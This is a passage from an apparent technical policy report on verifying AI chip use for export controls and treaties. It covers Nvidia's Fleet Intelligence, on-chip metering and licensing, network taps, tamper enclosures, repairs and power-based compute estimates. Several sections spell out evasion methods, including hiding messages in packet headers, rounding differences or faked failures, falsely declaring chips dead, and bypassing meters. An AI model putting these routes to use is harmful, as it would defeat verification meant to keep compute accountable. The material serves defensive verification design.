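All of these costs are small compared with the value of the smuggled chips that location checks are meant to detect. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) assessed the viability and cost of such checks in their 2026 report *Tracking AI Chips*. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with Jacob Feldgoise, one of those researchers, cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. At the average Hopper price of $25,000, those chips would be worth about $11 billion. Running the most expensive landmark network for a year would cost as much as 500 of those chips.

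Investigating chips that stop responding would probably cost more than the landmarks, though, and on any large site most of those chips will just be broken. That cost would depend on how many chips fail and how good their disposal records are, and a budget for servers doesn't include it.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a free service for owners and users of its data center chips, is the largest working example of identity and location checks for AI chips. TRT World reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had privately demonstrated an optional software update that would estimate a chip's location from delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers. According to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026), the service became generally available in May 2026.

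The customer installs a software agent on each server. Nvidia says the agent collects power use, temperature, utilization, memory bandwidth, errors and the condition of network links, and sends them to a dashboard. The agent only reads data and can't change the server's settings, and Nvidia has published its source code so that customers can check this. Every day, or whenever the customer asks, the agent also collects signed measurements from each GPU. An Nvidia service compares these with reference values created along with the GPU's firmware and returns a pass or a fail.

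Fleet Intelligence supports three generations of Nvidia chips (from oldest to newest, Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin), but attestation works only on the newer two. The H100, a Hopper chip, already has fused keys and can sign reports, so the missing support is probably a software choice rather than a hardware limit. Fleet Intelligence does not support the older Ampere generation, although in 2025 Nvidia was exploring ways to include it. Chips can therefore lack monitoring because their maker has not written or maintained the software, even when the hardware would allow it.

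Nvidia's documents are less clear about location. In Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, a newly enrolled server appears as "Unassigned" until the operator assigns it to a "compute zone" such as a data center or a country. Because the operator declares the zone, a smuggler could enter a false one. Neither the guide nor Nvidia's technical introduction describes the delay measurements reported in 2025. If the service uses them, a regulator would want to know how many landmarks it has and how Nvidia handles a chip whose measured delays don't fit its zone.

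The guide also describes how Nvidia handles some routine replacement. To enroll a server, an operator creates a token, a kind of temporary password, and gives it to the agent. The operator can set an expiry date for the token and revoke it later. Tokens identify the agent's installation, not the chips, so revoking one is not a substitute for revoking a chip's key. The service keeps data for 365 days by default, so a regulator who wanted a chip's full five- or six-year history would need to save copies or have the operator choose a longer period.

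On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The service is meant to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia said that the service covered more than 100,000 data center GPUs, and that the company would keep checking customers' sites in person after delivery. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, cites Bloomberg's view that this was a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. The announcement came a day before Nvidia's chief executive was due to face Congress over reports that the company's most advanced chips had reached China.

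A hundred thousand GPUs would be only 2.5% of the about 4 million Hopper chips Nvidia has sold outside China, and Nvidia has shipped large numbers of Blackwells since. The new requirement should raise the number, but mostly among companies that operate openly. Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer that smuggled chips usually pass through a shell company or distributor in a third country, which relabels them and then disappears. A firm like that won't install the agent, and its failure to do so would be useful evidence only if Nvidia knew which chips it had bought and had told it to enroll them by a certain date.

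### Counting what a chip computes

A regulator needs a count of operations, not just a list of chips, to know how much compute went into a model. Ansari compares designs for counting operations on the chip, which differ in cost and in how well they would resist tampering.

The cheapest option is to use the performance counters that engineers use to find bugs and bottlenecks. The H100 already counts its arithmetic operations, memory accesses and data sent to other chips. But firmware can access these counters, and nobody designed them to stop an owner from changing the numbers. Ansari considers them useful for domestic regulation, where the operator is cooperative, but too weak against a determined adversary.

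In a flexHEG, the extra processor would sit between the AI chip and the outside world, inside a secure enclosure, where it could monitor every instruction and data transfer and count them itself. One enclosure is easier to protect than a whole chip, but a single successful break-in defeats the protection. No one has published a measurement of how much the chip would slow down if all its traffic passed through a second processor.

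James Petrie, a compute security researcher, has proposed spreading the protection over the chip instead. His design has thousands of small security blocks, each controlling a circuit the chip needs. Each block holds an allowance that falls as the chip computes, and shuts off its circuit when the allowance reaches zero. A block takes up to 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use up to 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. An attacker would have to disable many blocks, but all of them would be exposed on the chip's surface rather than behind a single barrier.

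Ansari rates on-chip metering as "requires R&D," a category for technically plausible ideas that have no working prototype. The review suggests using existing counters domestically for now and developing enclosed processors for international agreements.

Replacement complicates any of these designs because removing a chip also removes its usage counter. Suppose a developer trains a model on 16,000 chips and some fail partway through. The verifier has to include the failed chips' work in the total, but a dead chip can't sign a final reading. Collecting readings often limits how much work goes uncounted. In Meta's 54-day Llama 3 run, GPUs or their memory failed 220 times. If every failure had destroyed a chip and a full day's unreported count, the loss would have been 220 chip-days out of about 864,000, or 0.03%. Ordinary breakdowns therefore have little effect on the total if readings are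 collected at least daily. A developer could hide more usage by falsely claiming that many chips failed just before reporting.

### Licenses that expire

Licensing goes beyond counting, because the chip works only while it holds a valid license, a message signed by some authority and addressed to that chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes "offline licensing," in which high-performance chips would run only with such a license. In a version from the RAND Corporation that Ansari reviews, a GPU whose license had lapsed would fall to 1% of its normal performance. Intel already uses a similar idea commercially, selling some processors with features that customers pay to unlock.

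Licenses work much better than reports when a chip stops communicating. A chip that only reports can keep computing after it goes missing, and nobody may notice, whereas a licensed chip stops receiving renewals and soon becomes nearly useless. The authority wouldn't have to find it, and a chip falsely declared dead would lose most of its value. Short licenses also limit what a thief gains from a chip's remaining allowance.

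The same property makes licensing risky for honest owners. If the authority's servers failed, or a political dispute stopped renewals, working data centers would shut down. Someone would also have to keep issuing licenses for as long as the chips were in use, perhaps many years after the agreement behind the scheme had changed or collapsed. Ansari rates hardware off-switches as "requires R&D" and considers remote disablement politically speculative, since many states would refuse to give a foreign authority that power. The system's designers, as much as chip makers, need to consider who should be able to authorize licenses and changes to them.

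A related proposal would let chips communicate at high speed only within a fixed, preauthorized set, so that owners couldn't combine them into a large cluster. At a 9% annual failure rate, a set of 64 chips would lose about six a year, and each replacement would need authorization before it could join. Ansari rates chip-level limits of this kind as speculative and reports that companies have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections. Better methods for training over such connections would weaken the limits without reducing the work of authorizing replacements.

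### What firmware can add after sale

The table shows what an update can add to chips already in service and what needs new silicon, along with Ansari's ratings. "Near-term" means the remaining work requires engineering but no basic research.

| Feature | What software or firmware can add | What the silicon must already contain | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Reporting software; new reference values | A private key and a root of trust | Near-term using commercial technology; requires R&D to resist a state |
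| Delay-based location | Software that answers landmarks | The same key and root of trust | Near-term; requires R&D for tamper-resistant hardware |
| Usage counting | Signed readings of existing counters | Counters that the owner can't alter | Requires R&D |
| Licenses and off-switches | New licenses and new terms | Circuits that check a license and stop the chip | Requires R&D |

Location checks are the clearest case for an update. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a policy proposal, argues that exporters could introduce them quickly because they use functions already on advanced chips. IAPS has estimated that this could take as little as six months, whereas Transformer gives a figure of two to three years for major changes to a chip's architecture. The Chip Security Act, a U.S. bill, would accept location checks that use software, firmware or hardware. Congress was still negotiating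 the bill in November 2026, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026).

Firmware updates depend on both the chip's owner and its maker. An owner can decline to install an update, and a smuggler would. Secure boot accepts only firmware signed by the maker, so a regulator can't add a feature to old chips if the maker has gone out of business or stopped supporting them. Makers concentrate on the chips they are selling, but a monitoring system has to cover chips until they stop running, so a rule that required monitoring would probably also have to require security updates for a set number of years after the last sale.

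Some of a chip's security features cannot be changed after it leaves the factory. Ansari cites a warning from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, that if a cryptographic method built into the hardware becomes obsolete, the only solution is to replace the hardware. Petrie's security blocks would be especially hard to update because their circuits are built for one signature method, ECDSA, which a large enough quantum computer could break. They also keep the licensing authority's public key in memory that the factory writes once. If someone stole the matching private key, they could issue licenses for every chip of that design, and no update could stop them. Designers could reduce the risk by including several public keys and more than one signature method, but this would require more transistors and more code to check.

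It makes sense to build as little as possible permanently into the silicon: a key, a root of trust, counters that owners can't reset and perhaps a way to stop the chip. Rules, thresholds and landmark addresses change more often, so they belong in software. But whoever can update the software can also change what the chip reports, and a rival government would immediately notice this weakness.

### Whether a rival state could trust the chip

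The most serious objection to on-chip monitoring is that a government may not trust a chip designed by another country's company. China's cybersecurity regulator has already questioned Nvidia about whether tracking features could serve as backdoors, or hidden ways for outsiders to get into the system, which Nvidia denies. Transformer reports industry worries that foreign customers will turn to suppliers such as Huawei if American chips come with surveillance features. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) also warns that the Chip Security Act would create an "attack surface," giving intruders more places to try to break in.

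Supporters reply that a location check needs very little access. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, rejects comparisons with the Clipper Chip, a U.S. government design from the 1990s with a built-in way for police to read encrypted messages. A landmark only receives a signed number and measures how long it took to arrive. It doesn't need to read the owner's data and can't switch the chip off.

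That is a good answer for a customer worried about the location check itself, but it does less to reassure a government that suspects the chip contains something else. The government can inspect the published code of Nvidia's agent, but it can't easily confirm that the chip's billions of transistors match the design, or that Nvidia won't someday sign a malicious update under pressure from the US government. The same reason for suspicion existed before anyone proposed location checks, and Chinese companies have bought Nvidia's chips anyway. Monitoring makes this existing risk more visible and may increase it somewhat.

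A treaty would raise a different problem, because the chips would have to report accurately on their own maker's country. If China relied on Nvidia's chips to verify American compliance, it would have to worry that the U.S. government could make Nvidia issue certificates for chips that don't exist, approve firmware that undercounts, or leave some chips out of the records. The Clipper Chip reply doesn't address this, because the fear is of false reports rather than spying. The United States would have the same doubts about reports from Huawei's chips. Today's attestation offers little help, because the maker issues the keys, publishes the reference values and, in Fleet Intelligence, runs the service that decides whether a chip passes.

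Some of these roles could go to others. Each government could run its own verification service, so it wouldn't have to accept the maker's pass or fail result. Ansari reports that the flexHEG designers recommend open designs for the root of trust, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, which engineers on both sides could study. The engineers would then need evidence that the factory had built the design they studied. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a study from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, finds that no single technique protects against tampering during production. It proposes that neutral third parties carry out several layers of checks, with the strictest for the most critical chips.

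Inspectors might also take sample chips apart and compare them with the design. This destroys the samples, so it can support conclusions about a production batch but can't verify every chip in it. The work would start again with each new generation, because examining a Blackwell chip would reveal little about its successor. New designs arrive every year or two, so governments that distrust each other might not finish examining a chip until its owners were preparing to replace it. They could shorten the work by keeping one small security component unchanged across generations and examining the rest less closely, but they would still need to check that nothing else on the new chip could bypass it.

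## Network taps and sealed enclosures added to existing servers

A verifier who doesn't trust a chip can monitor it from outside by recording the data on its cables or sealing it in a case with a separate monitoring device. Such a device can outlast the chip because it depends only on the connection between them. For example, a tap on an optical fiber works the same way with any chip as long as the link keeps the same speed and signal format, so a technician can replace the chip without touching the tap or its keys.

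External devices still depend on the hardware generation to some extent. A tap has to handle its link's full data rate, a plug-in monitor needs a slot that fits it, and an enclosure has to fit around the server and let out its heat. These demands increase closer to the chip. According to Petrie and Aarne, an H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its own memory, 900 with neighboring chips and 128 with the wider network. A monitor on the memory would have to handle over 20 times as much data as one on the network connection, and engineers would probably have to redesign the memory monitor for every new chip.

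### One request through a network tap

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's 2026 working draft from MIRI, describes a monitoring system that rival governments could add to existing data centers. Neither side would have to trust the other's chips. The only parts both would have to trust are simple optical components, which inspectors can examine under a microscope. Nobody had built the whole system at the time of the draft, but the design is detailed enough to trace a single chatbot question through it.

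The question arrives over an optical fiber leading to a pod, a group of perhaps a few hundred AI chips with no other connection to the outside. On the way, a splitter sends one copy of the signal to the server and another to the tap. The simplest kind of splitter is two glass fibers fused together so that some of the light crosses from one to the other. The model's answer leaves over the same link, so the tap receives that too.

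The tap turns the light into bits, groups the data packets and computes a hash of each group, a short fingerprint like the ones attestation uses for firmware. Its circuits are fixed, so there is no software for an intruder to change. It doesn't separate one user's question from the next, and it sends only hashes to the verifier. A hash doesn't reveal the data, but it lets the verifier detect whether the prover later alters the data.

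The prover needs to be sure that the tap isn't leaking secrets along with the hashes. A second splitter gives the prover a copy of everything the tap sends, and the prover recomputes the hashes to check them. The prover also controls a relay that resends the hashes as new pulses of light, which removes any message hidden in the timing or shape of the original signal. The verifier gets a copy of the relay's output to check that the prover hasn't altered anything.

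The prover stores the original data, or whatever it needs to reproduce them, along with a manifest that lists which hashes belong to which request. The verifier can pick some hashes at random at any later date. These hashes go through a one-way link into an isolated room of computers inside the data center, and the prover must supply the matching data.

The room holds at least three sets of computers, including one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each set checks the data against the hashes, reassembles the packets and reruns the model on the question to see if it gives the recorded answer. Rerunning a large model takes fast AI chips that one side or the other may not trust. A small trusted computer therefore gives those chips the question without the recorded answer, so a rigged chip can't copy it.

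If the answers match, software checks whether the prover was allowed to use the model in this way, for example whether the model was on an approved list. The computers release nothing unless all three sets agree, and by default the result contains little more than the hashes they checked. A prover who can't supply data matching a hash fails the audit outright. If a rerun gives a different answer, the two sides have to investigate, because the cause could be cheating or a technical fault. They also have to investigate if the three sets disagree.

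Rerunning every request would take about as much computing as answering it did, so the verifier relies on samples. Suppose a fraction *p* of the recorded requests broke the rules, and every check of such a request found the problem. The chance of catching at least one in *n* random checks would be

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

With 300 checks, the verifier has a 95% chance of catching a violation rate of 1%. A rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks. The number of checks doesn't depend on the size of the data center, so it need not rise when a refresh adds computing capacity. But 1% of a bigger data center's work is more computing, so a verifier who cares about the total amount of hidden work would have to check more requests as the site grew.

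### Why the tap is on the frontend network

A data center's frontend network connects servers to users and the outside world, while its backend networks connect the chips to each other and to storage. Cankaya puts the taps on the frontend because the backend carries far more data, which makes it expensive to tap. Backend links are also sensitive to delay, so a device that altered their traffic would slow the chips down. The links between chips mostly carry tensors, arrays of numbers from the middle of a calculation, which mean little on their own, while users' questions and the answers to them travel over the frontend.

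A frontend tap misses any traffic that stays inside the pod. This matters less for inference, because a few hundred chips can run a whole model and its answers have to leave the pod. Training may take thousands of chips, so the tapped boundary would have to enclose all of them, or the verifier would have to record random samples of backend traffic. Cankaya leaves open whether optical splitters would work reliably on the fastest backend links.

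A prover could also secretly train a model inside the boundary, though it would have to get the model past the tap or use it there. Cankaya suggests detecting this with memory challenges, in which the verifier asks a server for random pieces of data it should be holding and times the reply. If the server's memory is full of data the verifier chose, it has no room for a hidden model. To Cankaya's knowledge, nobody had shown that such a test could distinguish one server's memory from its neighbor's over a network.

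### Fingerprinting a whole cluster's traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, describes the tap in more detail. It proposes a gateway on every link between the data center and the outside world. The gateway hashes the contents of all traffic and removes hidden messages from the parts it doesn't hash.

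A sender can hide messages in packet headers because it can fill in some of the fields freely. Choosing between two port numbers, for instance, sends one bit per connection, or about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 connections a second. The gateway overwrites these fields with random numbers. Neither side may choose the numbers, so each commits to a secret value, both then reveal their values, and the gateway combines them. The gateway also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries less information.

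Cankaya and colleagues estimate how much data the prover would have to keep for a site with 100,000 Hopper GPUs. They assume that each GPU produces 2,000 tokens (fragments of words) a second, and that each token is sent in its own 200-byte message. The site would then send out 40 gigabytes a second, less than a twentieth of what one H100 can exchange with neighboring GPUs. Storing a year of this traffic would take 1,260 petabytes of hard drives, which would cost about €22.5 million at early 2026 prices. They estimate that this is under 1% of the cost of such a data center.

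That figure covers only the drives, without backup copies or the servers to run them. The volume is a deliberate worst case, and packing several tokens into each message or compressing the data would shrink it greatly. The verifier would need another 200 petabytes a year to store a separate hash of every message, but only 2 petabytes if the gateway hashed messages in groups of 100. The other traffic on the frontend is a larger uncertainty. The estimate includes the model's answers and treats users' questions as negligible, but software downloads, file transfers and remote logins also use these links. Cankaya's later draft lists the actual mix of traffic as an open question.

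The team built no hardware and measured only a Python simulation, which handled about 39 megabits a second. A single 100-gigabit link can carry roughly 2,500 times as much. Evidence that a real gateway could keep up comes from other people's work on its parts. Published figures suggest that one mid-range FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rewire after manufacture, could hash 410 gigabits a second using about 13% of its logic. Researchers at Rice University have built a device that scrubs packet headers at high speed, and the German stock exchange uses dozens of FPGA devices to record its trading traffic. Speed therefore looks like a solvable problem. Nobody has tested a combined device, so it is unknown whether one would hold up against a government.

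The biggest remaining leak is in the model's answers. AI chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how they divide up the work, so a rerun may not match the original exactly, and a prover could hide a message in the differences that the verifier tolerates. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this leak at about 0.1 bits per token. If a prover controlled every answer from 200,000 busy GPUs, it could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

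The remedy is to make reruns exact, which would require the prover to record the chip model, the software versions, how it split the work across chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Cankaya argues that a software emulator could then reproduce the original rounding on different hardware, and has demonstrated this on a small model with 4 billion parameters. The emulator is an unoptimized proof of concept, and how much computation it would need for frontier models is unknown.

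The prover can also send messages by faking breakdowns, because it can choose when an answer breaks off. The paper estimates that honest failures at a site with 200,000 GPUs would hide only about a kilobit a day of such messages, and suggests watching for unusual failure rates. That works best when the verifier knows the normal rate, which would be uncertain for months after a refresh brings in new chips. During those months, a prover could fake more failures without being detected.

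Neither design works if data can leave by another route, such as radio signals or fluctuations on the power lines. Cankaya thinks engineers could keep these hidden channels below kilobits per second but not eliminate them, and considers today's shielded rooms too slow and costly to build in large numbers. Cankaya is also the lead author of the gateway paper, so the two works aren't independent evidence.

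### What repairs and refreshes do to a tap

When a technician replaces a chip behind a network tap, the tap keeps its keys and its record continues, whereas on-chip monitoring would need thousands of key changes a year at a large site. But with chips failing every day, technicians would constantly be going in and out of the monitored area, and any of them could install a transmitter or carry out results on a drive.

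Cankaya would therefore monitor everyone who enters and every device they touch. Before a server leaves, the verifier could also have it wiped by filling it with random data and checking that the data are there. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for a pod's working memory and hours for its drives. It might not be possible to run this check on a broken server, in which case keeping or destroying its drives would be safest.

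Neither work discusses what happens when the owner replaces a whole generation of equipment, so the table is inferred from how the parts work.

| Part | At a refresh | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Optical splitters | Often stay | They contain no electronics, but they divert some of the light, and faster links may have less to spare |
| Transceivers in the tap | Replace if the link changes | They have to match the link's speed and signal format |
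| Hashing circuits | Stay if they have spare capacity | A 100-gigabit link needs about 3 of the hashing units in the published figures; an 800-gigabit link needs about 24 |
| Cabling and pod boundary | Redraw and inspect again | New racks group chips differently and put cables in new places |
| Hardware or emulator for reruns | Add the new, keep the old | Different chip models round numbers differently |
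| Hash format and stored hashes | Stay | The hash of a piece of data doesn't depend on the chip or link that carried it |
| Audit procedure | Stays | The rules for sampling, isolation and release need not mention a chip model |

If an agreement let the verifier challenge records up to five years old, the isolated room used for reruns would need some of the old chips, or an accurate emulator of them, for five years after the last one left the data center. Keeping a few old servers is simple until they start to fail and nobody sells spares. An emulator doesn't wear out, but someone has to determine how each new chip rounds numbers and convince both governments that the emulator does the same.

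The electronics in a tap would probably last about as long as the network equipment around them, which companies write off over roughly six years. A tap can therefore outlast many individual chips but still last through only a few hardware refreshes. When a network link is replaced, the two sides would have to install and test the new tap before the new link carried any traffic, to avoid a gap in the record.

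### A monitor sealed in with the chip

FlexHEG, proposed in the ARIA reports, puts the monitor much closer to the chip. Petrie and Aarne call its extra processor the guarantee processor. They want it to work independently of the secure enclosure around it, so that different parties could design and make the processor and the enclosure.

The guarantee processor would be small and its design public, so that each side could check it for hidden functions. It would check whether the AI chip's work complied with an agreed rule and, if so, sign a certificate without revealing the model. For example, the developer could declare each calculation, and the guarantee processor could redo a random part of it. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving it enough computing power to duplicate the work of one of the 192 processing blocks on a Blackwell chip, about half a percent of the total. A faster AI chip would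 need a faster guarantee processor to keep the same rate of checking, so the guarantee processor would tend to become outdated along with the chip.

In the strongest version, the guarantee processor controls an interlock, a component on the only path for data into and out of the AI chip. The interlock can read the traffic directly, without relying on the chip's own reports, and can restrict which other chips receive it. Before a job starts, the operator declares which chips will send data to which. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of its chip's declared partners, and an outside authority may have to approve the list. The processor then encrypts outgoing data with a temporary key and gives that key only to those partners, so no other chip can read the data.

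The interlock could also largely solve the problem of losing usage counts when a chip breaks. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, each interlock keeps a log of the operations behind its chip's data, with a separate entry for every chip that contributed, and sends the log with the data. Suppose one chip does 2,000 operations and passes the result to another, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. A single running total would count the 2,000 twice. With separate entries, each interlock keeps the highest figure it has received for each chip, and the total comes to 3,000. A log covering a million chips would take only about 30 megabytes.

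These logs store a chip's count in many places. If the chip fails, the verifier can read its last figure from any chip that used its data, and loses only the record of work done since the chip last sent something. This follows from Petrie and Aarne's scheme, though they don't present it as a remedy for breakdowns.

Most of this equipment exists only as a design. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne mentioned a prototype, but it measured a chip's power use and was not an interlock. They estimated that an outside team would need $10–100 million to build a working version, and that deployment could take two to four years if the parts fitted easily into current hardware. Otherwise, deployment would have to wait for chip makers to include the parts in new products.

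### Retrofitted and factory-built versions

A chip maker could build the guarantee processor into the AI chip, or another company could add it to a finished server. The table compares some of the options that Petrie and Aarne discuss, and its last column is an inference.

| Version | Main advantage | Main weakness | At a refresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit on the AI chip | Best access to data; hardest to bypass | Needs the chip maker's help and years of lead time | Goes with the chip, though the next chip could reuse the design |
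| Replacement network card | On the data path between servers; another company could make it | Disrupts the owner's network systems | Replace when links get faster |
| Plug-in management module | Easy to swap; little effect on performance | Off the main data path, so easier to feed false readings | May fit the next server if the slot standard lasts |

Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising option for an outside developer. The card already handles traffic between servers and can read the AI chip's memory. Amazon puts its own network cards in Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 linked GPUs, so swapping in another company's card is at least possible. But a large cloud company would have to adapt or replace some of the software and hardware it uses to manage its network. Petrie and Aarne also acknowledge that an interlock might need more frequent upgrades than a passive monitor,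 because it has to keep up with the data passing through it. They want the card to handle 800 gigabits a second, with a way to reach 1,600.

Retrofitted parts are easier to disconnect than circuits on the chip. An owner might also divert some servers before anyone fits the parts, whereas a built-in monitor would be in place when the chip left the factory. But only a retrofit can monitor chips already made without built-in monitors, and one design might work with several makers' products.

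### What an enclosure has to do

A tamper-evident enclosure shows that someone has opened it, which is enough if inspectors visit and the owner fears getting caught. A tamper-responsive enclosure immediately erases its keys or permanently disables the chip, so it could also stop an owner who had decided to break an agreement openly. One way to detect tampering is to embed a mesh of fine wires in the walls and monitor its electrical properties, which change if anyone cuts through. Another is to derive the secret key from the mesh's physical irregularities, so that damaging the mesh destroys the key. Active sensors need a battery to keep working when the server is unplugged, and someone eventually has to replace it.

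Similar protection already exists for small devices that store encryption keys. Petrie and Aarne counted four products with the top rating under FIPS 140, the U.S. standard for such devices. Nobody has publicly broken them, although researchers did break an older IBM model. AI chips are harder to enclose because they produce so much heat, up to 1,200 watts each for Nvidia's B200. Air or coolant has to pass through the walls without leaving an opening for tools. Petrie and Aarne think a government could probably defeat even the best current enclosures, but they can't estimate what this would cost per device. If defeating each enclosure took days of skilled work, a government could do it to a few servers but might struggle to hide doing it to thousands.

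TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware. Cankaya and colleagues cite the company's work (Happel, 2026) as an example of a tamper-proof enclosure for AI chips. In a recruitment notice for the company, jonathan h describes a product that prevents changes as small as nanometers, to stop attackers from stealing models or disabling monitoring features on the chip. This is the company's own description, not a test result. The company was hiring an engineer to design and prototype hardware, which suggests that development was still under way.

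Companies may pay for some of this work to protect their own models from theft. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for shielded rack enclosures and for AI chips that protect a model even when someone physically attacks the hardware. Monitoring could reuse the materials and sensors, but its enclosures have to resist the equipment's owner instead of outsiders. The owner has unsupervised access to the building and can practice on identical servers elsewhere.

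### Repairing a sealed server

Petrie and Aarne leave the maintenance procedure for a future project, so the steps here are an inference from their design. When one of the eight AI chips in a sealed server fails, the operator reports the fault, and the verifier collects a final signed reading and checks the seal. The operator then erases the server's data to keep secrets from the inspectors and to prevent results from leaving with the broken part. If the enclosure is tamper-responsive, someone also has to authorize the opening, or the enclosure will disable the seven good chips along with the bad one. At the $25,000 average price of a Hopper chip, that would waste $175,000. The authorization procedure would be a target, because anyone who could fake it could open the enclosure at will.

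Inspectors from both sides watch the technician open the enclosure and replace the chip. They record the serial numbers of the old and new parts and take charge of the old one. They then have to inspect the whole interior, because someone could have used the repair to add a wire near one of the other chips. Reference photographs would help, but the inspectors would need a new set for each server model.

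The technician then reseals the server. If opening it damaged the mesh, the server needs a new enclosure, or at least a new section of wall. The verifier measures the new seal, revokes the dead chip's key and enrolls its replacement. If the guarantee processor's secret key came from the old mesh, the processor needs a new key too. Every other device that communicates with the server must receive the new public keys before the server can rejoin a cluster.

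How often this happens depends on the number of chips behind one seal. The table assumes that 9% of chips fail each year, independently of each other, and that each failure requires a repair.

| Chips in one enclosure | Chance of at least one failure in a year | Average failures per year | Other chips exposed at each repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0.09 | 0 |
| 8 | 53% | 0.7 | 7 |
| 72 | 99.9% | 6.5 | 71 |

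A site with 100,000 chips would have 9,000 chip repairs a year, whatever the size of its enclosures. If each repair took two inspectors four hours, the site would need about 40 full-time inspectors. A larger enclosure takes more working chips out of service during each repair. If each repair meant waiting an extra day for inspection, the site would lose about 0.2% of its capacity over a year with eight chips behind each seal, and about 1.8% with 72. GPUs and their memory caused only about half of the interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 training run, so the number of openings could be higher unless designers kept other parts, such as fans and power supplies, outside the seal.

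Small enclosures therefore seem better for repairs, but they are harder to design. Petrie and Aarne expect large enclosures to be quicker to develop, since they don't have to fit tightly around a particular chip, and one that matched a standard rack might remain usable when the servers inside are replaced. However, an attacker who got through one wall would reach many chips.

Operators could reduce how often enclosures are opened by letting failed chips accumulate. A rack of 72 chips that inspectors opened once a quarter would have, on average, about one dead chip waiting for repair, a loss of just over 1%. This works only if the other chips can keep running without the dead one. Petrie and Aarne think that would be easier in an NVL72, where the chips connect through central switches, than in Google's TPU grids, where a dead chip interrupts the routes between its neighbors.

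Owners could also install spare chips and leave the enclosure shut until the next refresh, much as makers of solid-state drives include spare memory. At a 9% annual failure rate, a rack would need about 115 chips at the start to have 72 working after five years. But the 9% figure measures interruptions, not dead chips. If only 2% of chips died each year, 80 would be enough. An owner might accept 8 spare chips per rack to avoid inspections, but probably not 43, so a verifier would need data on how often chips die before deciding whether to seal whole racks.

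## Power meters, cameras and other instruments fixed to the building

Meters on cables and pipes, cameras on walls and checks at a gate can stay in service through several hardware refreshes. Technicians can replace every chip in a hall without touching the hall's electricity meter, whereas they have to break a seal to replace even one chip in a sealed server. However, these instruments provide indirect evidence. An electricity meter measures watts, and the verifier needs other information to work out how many operations that power could have supported.

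### Where the meters go

A verifier could measure electricity where it enters the site, at each rack or at each chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), notes that a few standard electricity meters may be enough for a whole data center. Precise readings for single chips may require a redesigned server, with an extra part between each chip and its power supply. That part would be removed with the server. A meter beside the site's transformers could stay as long as they do, typically 15 to 25 years, although its electronics would need replacing during that time.

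The long-lived positions also give the least precise measurements. A site meter includes the power used by pumps, fans, ordinary processors and network switches, so the verifier has to estimate their share and subtract it. Baker and colleagues think that keeping errors small might require one sensor for every AI chip, or millions of devices, but that one per rack might be enough if the verifier accepted larger errors. In the MIRI report *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate that sensors for chip activity are one to three years away, and that mass production could take many months to a couple of years.

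Cooling gives the verifier a second measurement. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and the heat that water carries away is

$$P = \dot{m}\,c\,\Delta T$$

where *ṁ* is the flow of water in kilograms per second, *c* is the heat needed to warm a kilogram by one degree (about 4,190 joules) and Δ*T* is the rise in temperature. If the water warms by 10°C, removing 100 megawatts (MW) takes about 2,400 kilograms a second. A prover who ran a hidden cable around the power meter would have to hide that cable's heat as well. Baker and colleagues suggest checking power readings against heat and cooling equipment, and inspecting for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators. In a hall that cools its processors with liquid, air still carries some of the heat, so the verifier would have to measure both.

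### From megawatts to computing capacity

Compute accounting compares the computing that a site could have done with the computing that its operator can explain. A simple estimate of peak capacity is

$$C = P_{\text{IT}} \times e$$

where *P*<sub>IT</sub> is the power going to computing equipment, without cooling, and *e* is the number of operations per second that the chips can do for each watt.

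Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the speed and power per chip for two successive Nvidia generations. The speed is each chip's on-paper figure. The power is that of a standard server divided by the number of chips in it, plus 14% for other computing equipment. The table applies these figures to a site whose meter shows 100 MW of IT power.

| | H100 (Hopper) | GB200 (Blackwell) |
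|---|---|---|
| IT power per chip | 1,453 W | 2,090 W |
| Peak 8-bit speed per chip | 1.98 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 5.01 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |
| Speed per watt | 1.36 × 10¹² FLOP/s | 2.40 × 10¹² FLOP/s |
| Chips on 100 MW | 68,800 | 47,800 |
| Peak capacity of 100 MW | 1.36 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 2.40 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s |

After a full refresh, the meter would still show 100 MW, but the site would have 76% more computing capacity from 30% fewer chips. The two generations first shipped about two years apart, so speed per watt grew by roughly a third each year. Scher and Thiergart cite a faster trend of 1.6 times a year. Over the six years that many owners expect a server to last, a site with a constant meter reading would increase its capacity about fivefold at the slower rate and seventeenfold at the faster one. A limit set in megawatts would therefore allow more computing after every refresh.

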